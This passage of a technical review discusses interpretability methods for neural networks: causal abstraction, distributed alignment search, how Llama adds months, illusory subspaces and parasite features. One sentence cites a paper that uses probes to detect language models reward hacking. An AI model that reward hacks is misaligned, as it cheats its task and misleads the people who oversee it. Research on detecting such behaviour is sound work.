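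Researchers can swap activations between runs to test whether they hold a label for a drink's position or the word for the drink itself. Suppose Bob's bottle comes second in the source story and contains tea, while the second drink in the base story is coffee. A researcher copies the activations at the last word of the source question into the base run. The model should answer "coffee" if those activations hold only the label "second", and "tea" if they already hold the word. Prakash and colleagues found the label in the middle layers and the word in later ones. When a story states that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to add what the observed character did to the observer's beliefs.

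Order of appearance is only one cue a model could use. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Geiger designed inputs so that each possible cue leads to a different answer. In a small example of this design, the base input is "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Tim loves tea, Joe loves ham. Who loves ham?" and the source input is "Joe loves jam, Tim loves pie, Ann loves tea, Bob loves ham. Who loves pie?" The researcher copies the activations at the end of the source question from a layer just before the model retrieves the name.

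| What the copied activations hold | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| A position (the second person) | Bob |
| The food (whoever loves pie) | Ann |
| A pointer to the name | Tim |
| Nothing that matters | Joe |

(Tim is also the source's own answer, so this case alone can't separate a pointer from a name that the model has already retrieved. A source whose answer doesn't occur in the base would do it, because a pointer would then have nothing to find.)

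Across ten tasks, the nine models relied more on the other two cues in the middle of a list. Position is unreliable there, as it was when Li and colleagues sorted their inputs. A causal model that mixes all three cues reached 95% agreement with the language models' output probabilities. In both studies, most of the work was choosing inputs.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study with Geiger as one of three senior authors, found that Llama-3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. Although language models represent the months as a circle, Llama doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around it.

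The team tested months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. For each, they used DAS to look for three variables at the last word of the prompt: the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the result. On the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping the starting point or the offset just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Right after it, that rate fell by about 80 points for the starting month and reached 100% for the result, so the model combines the starting point and the offset in that feed-forward part.

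The more surprising evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Copying the result subspace from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February", and it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. The team also copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if one counts the odd error of answering 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. Even when the copied question was one the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions, so Llama can often do the addition and then fail to turn the sum into a month.

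Feucht and colleagues then examined the subspace and found that the model places the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so 6 + 8 can be placed there without any carry. The circle with period 100 gives the rough size of the sum. This may explain why the benchmark results showed only faint signs of a carry variable in the same model.

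Just 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward part, perform most of this computation. Disabling them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas disabling all the others there left it at 86%. The team also changed answers about months by moving the sum along the circles, but had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that their account is incomplete. They studied only forward addition in one model and didn't work out how Llama turns 14 into February.

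I would count this as the best advertisement so far for Geiger's approach.

 Anyone who had only plotted the activations would have seen the circle of months and guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Curved representations at Goodfire

The circles are nonetheless real, and Goodfire spent much of 2026 studying shapes like them. Its paper *The World Inside Neural Networks*, with Geiger as first author, argues that networks often store a concept along a curve or surface instead of a straight direction. The example is a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions form a curve. When the team moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump to an unrelated place.

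Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which has Geiger and Goodman among its authors, repeats the test with weekdays in Llama-3.1 8B. Moving the activations around the circle shifts probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while cutting straight across it gives some probability to words that aren't weekdays. The team also searched for interventions that would make the output probabilities follow the natural cycle, and the path they found through the activations had nearly the same shape as the circle.

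This is a problem for steering with a fixed vector, but less of a problem for DAS. A plane can contain a whole circle, and a swap copies a point that the model reached on a real input, so the copied point lies on the circle and not in the empty middle. But DAS can't describe the shape inside the subspace it finds.

Goodfire hasn't settled on Geiger's methods. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a Goodfire paper with Geiger among its eighteen authors, detects cheating with probes, the tool that his 2021 paper criticised. Probes are a reasonable choice here because a detector only needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses it. Other colleagues are returning to single neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,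 argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. The 28 addition neurons fit this view fairly well, although Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find them.

### Uptake beyond the circle

The strongest evidence of Geiger's influence is a group with no ties to him using his method for its own purposes. Minder, Du and colleagues did this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2025). A model that reads "Paris is in England" can answer questions from that text or from what it learned in training. The team trained models to do either on request, then used a search based on DAS to find a single direction, in one layer, that controls the choice. The direction also worked in versions of the models that the team had not trained for the task.

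In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), working in Patna and Belfast, used interchange intervention training, which they credit to Geiger. They study classifiers that process images and text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. They train a language model to explain the classifier's decisions, and a copy of the classifier's final part has to recover each decision from the explanation. During training they swap a random 20% of neurons in the original and the copy, and penalise any difference in the results. The method scored best on their own measure of faithfulness. But the swaps compare two networks of identical design and involve no readable algorithm, so they can't establish that the written explanations give the classifier's actual reasons.

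*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS, Boundless DAS and IIA. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Asiaee, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt, adopts the same vocabulary, treats IIA as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is, and works on the statistics of evaluating such claims. The course *AI Interpretability* spends one week on causal scrubbing and the next on causal abstraction.

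The evidence that the large laboratories use these methods is weaker. The clearest link to Google DeepMind is Neel Nanda, who works there. He, Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth and Geiger used DAS alongside simpler methods to find a direction for positive and negative sentiment. Because Geiger was a co-author, this work doesn't show whether DeepMind uses DAS without him. Geiger also worked with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which is better evidence of contact with the laboratories than of their adopting his methods.

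Anthropic's researchers run experiments that look similar to Geiger's. In a July 2026 paper on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they compute, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output it. They then swap one concept's coordinate for another's and check whether the answer changes. This looks like parallel work, because they trace the technique to earlier "lens" methods for reading activations as words, and they get the directions from the model's derivatives instead of searching for the variables of an algorithm. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire isn't evidence of uptake either. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the two companies discussed an acquisition or partnership, but OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

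Geiger's lecture on the "emerging causal paradigm" covers more than his own group's methods. It sets out several meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", taken from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. Some refer to a community, such as researchers worried about AI safety. The narrow technical meaning is "understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms", which depends on the kind of evidence used. Geiger argues that mediation and abstraction together provide the theory for this work. He also defends supervised methods, in which the researcher starts with a hypothesis, and considers the design of input pairs essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

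His claim about interventions is well supported, since many groups adopted them through mediation, independently of him. Causal abstraction has spread less widely. His lecture lists seventeen interpretability papers that explicitly use it. Geiger is an author of eight, and Potts, Icard or Goodman is an author of another five. Other researchers wrote the remaining four, and one of those, by Denis Sutter and colleagues, uses the framework to argue that causal abstraction is not enough.

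## What a successful swap proves: objections and replies

Studies that use Geiger's methods usually infer that a network implements an algorithm if swaps in the network have the results that the algorithm predicts. DAS makes this inference riskier because it searches for whatever coordinates make the swaps succeed. Critics argue that the search can create a match that isn't part of the network's own computation.

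### Illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) makes this objection with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into three activations, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, so only h3 carries x to the output.

Suppose we now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the part of their difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to store x, although h3 hasn't changed. This happens because the swap uses a difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to change h2, which can affect the output but is normally constant.

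Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 on indirect object identification. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names, but earlier circuit research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't reject DAS, which they also used to find a direction for name order in the model's residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. They confirmed that direction's role with further experiments.

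In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) criticize the test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer and checks whether the swap still works. They apply it to h3 alone, the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides consider the right answer. Removing the part with no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the right answer as an illusion.

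This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the remainder is less than half a unit long and a shorter vector makes a smaller change. Makelov's code rescales the remainder to length 1, which closes the gap, because a swap along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but incorrectly say that it widens the gap. The illusory direction has the same rescaled remainder, however, so it passes too, and the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

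Wu and colleagues' other argument is better. The output 2h2 + h3 can also be written as (h1 + h2) + (h2 − h1) + h3, which for any input is x − x + x. In this form, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel, and the swap changes one of them. Linear algebra gives no reason to treat the original activations as more real than these sums, so Wu and colleagues regard the result as a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues had considered this description and found it implausible that so many feed-forward layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. In the copying network, at least, the cancelling copies don't help to explain the output, which would be the same if h1 and h2 were deleted.

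The GPT-2 evidence is also weak. Wu and colleagues point out that IIA in the feed-forward layers was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov's team had measured how far the swap moved the scores of the two names, and those scores can move a long way without changing which name the model picks. By the usual standard of Geiger's group, DAS had found nothing in those layers. Geiger later became a co-author of the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024.

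### Activations the network never produces

No input to the copying network produces the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, including Potts, 2025) shows that interventions often create states that no input produces. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper also measures how far interventions with Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and vectors of average differences move language models' activations from their natural values.

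Many departures are harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, a swap can combine values that never occur together without affecting anything. Others are misleading. In one of their examples, adding the average difference between two classes makes a small network give the expected answer, "A", for an input of class B, but only by activating a unit that no natural input activates. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the network recognises A. Activating such a unit can also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another.

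To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. On the Alpaca price task, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, alignments trained with the penalty alone transferred better to classes left out of training. The risk remains, though, because even a small departure from natural activations can switch on a hidden unit.

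### Any algorithm in any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Geiger and colleagues use a variant of the matching circuit, with two inner variables, to show what a freer alignment map can do. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D2 is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it.

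This circuit can be described as if it compared two relations in separate steps, although it doesn't. Let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. B2 then indicates whether the second pair matches.

| Run | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with B2 copied from the source | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |

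The original two-step circuit predicts this "yes", and every other swap succeeds too. The translation between the two descriptions performs the comparison, which no rotation of D1 and D2 could do.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is always possible if alignment maps are unrestricted. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives a perfect match, under five assumptions:

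- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the later layers give that output.

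The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network that can bend the activation space. On the matching puzzle, IIA was close to perfect in every layer of a trained network, including the third, where rotations do badly. In small networks with random weights, IIA still exceeded 80%.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. Rotations better distinguished trained models from untrained ones. In the largest model, IIA with rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only after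 full training.

If researchers allow any map between a network and an algorithm, a match means nothing, but allowing only rotations assumes that networks store variables linearly, which isn't always true. Róbert Csordás, Geiger and others found small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size.

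Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and agree that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, in the minimal sense that the algorithm is a reliable guide to controlling the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who solves the matching puzzle with shapes and faces by judging sameness in general should also solve it with arrows. An algorithm supports this kind of prediction only if new inputs set its variables correctly, which is unlikely when the map has little to do with how the system works. As evidence, they cite Jing Huang and others, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as the price comparison in Turkish lira.

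Sutter's results partly support this reply. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. But the maps for random models worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher still has to decide how different the test inputs must be. The reply also doesn't include a rule for choosing the maps before the search, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. The reply therefore explains why a match can be worthless but doesn't resolve the dilemma.

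They also understate the experimental results when they write that reversible networks "could not even" learn the required interventions. That was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object, for which IIA stayed near 50%.

### Parasite features

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear map that joins two unrelated directions, one separating the inputs and the other steering the output. The paper uses a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman".

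Suppose a layer has one coordinate for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another for number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A swap of one coordinate under a linear map has the form

h* = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w, with r · w = 1,

where r is the direction from which the swap reads and w is the direction in which it writes. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), copying from "woman" into "man" adds (2, 4) and gives (1, 3), so the model continues with "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

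In standard DAS, r and w must be the same direction. The swap can then raise the number coordinate by at most half the difference in gender, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough. So a rotation can produce a parasite only if the separating signal is strong compared with the steering signal, which is why the paper's theorem for rotations needs stricter assumptions than its theorem for linear maps.

The experiments replaced the plain rotation of standard DAS with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5b, the map at the best layer shifted the odds between the two verb forms about 17-fold towards the target, compared with 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map shifted the odds about 12-fold, so the problem may also affect standard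 DAS.

The addition case is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed that models use a carry variable. In Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations had largely failed to find one, the more flexible map found a plane in layer 20 where swaps changed the answer by 10. But the model hardly needs this plane, since it still got 98.8% of additions right with the plane removed, compared with 99.1% both normally and with random planes removed.

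Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a further test of theirs gives stronger evidence. They trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by any chosen number from 1 to 9, although no sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7, for example. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps.

The earlier replies don't answer this objection. A parasite doesn't need directions that have no effect on later layers, so the defence against Makelov doesn't apply. The network may also reach the swapped state naturally on other inputs, so a check for unnatural activations can miss it. Generalisation doesn't rule out a parasite either. In another test, the team used the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to steer Llama's judgement of whether the sentence was positive. The map still worked on words absent from training,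 shifting the odds 37-fold.

Other checks help. The gender hypothesis fails before any swap, because a competent model continues "the woman" with "is". For the carry, the useful control was running the same search for an algorithm that must be false. The study of how Llama adds months has stronger evidence than an IIA score alone, because Feucht and colleagues also moved sums between different tasks and identified neurons the model needs for addition.

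### Several algorithms, limited tests

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can fit the same network, so a genuine match may not be the only one. Sometimes this is harmless, as with the two boundary-checking algorithms for Alpaca. But the circuit with D1 and D2 fits two rival accounts, one in which it finds the answer in a single step and another in which it compares two relations.

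Geiger and colleagues would choose between such accounts partly by simplicity. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would have a higher IIA, but the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it lets us call the exception a mistake and may predict more about new cases. This is sensible, but it means researchers can't choose an algorithm by IIA alone.

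IIA also depends on which inputs researchers test. Wu and colleagues write that an algorithm with an IIA of 100% is a faithful explanation "under the set of interventions we perform". In the hand-built network, for example, the false hypothesis that h3 alone holds B2 would score 100% if the tests left out inputs ending in (0, 1), because h4 would then always be 0.

### Doubts about the goal

Some researchers question whether detailed algorithms are worth looking for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead start from practical problems, try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision* doesn't criticise Geiger's work by name, and his own emphasis on prediction is similar. But it sets a harder standard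 than IIA, because an accurate explanation would also have to be more useful than a simpler method. In AxBench, which Geiger co-wrote, simple prompting outperformed the interventions.

Goodfire's November 2026 case for neurons, made by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, isn't directed at Geiger by name either. If they are right that neurons are the natural units, that is a bigger problem for DAS than for causal abstraction, because researchers could swap neurons directly without learning a map. There would then be much less room for illusions and parasites. The evidence is mixed. Sutter and colleagues found that swapping neurons generally worked worse than swapping rotated coordinates on the matching puzzle, but in the benchmark results for Llama, neurons were not far behind DAS.
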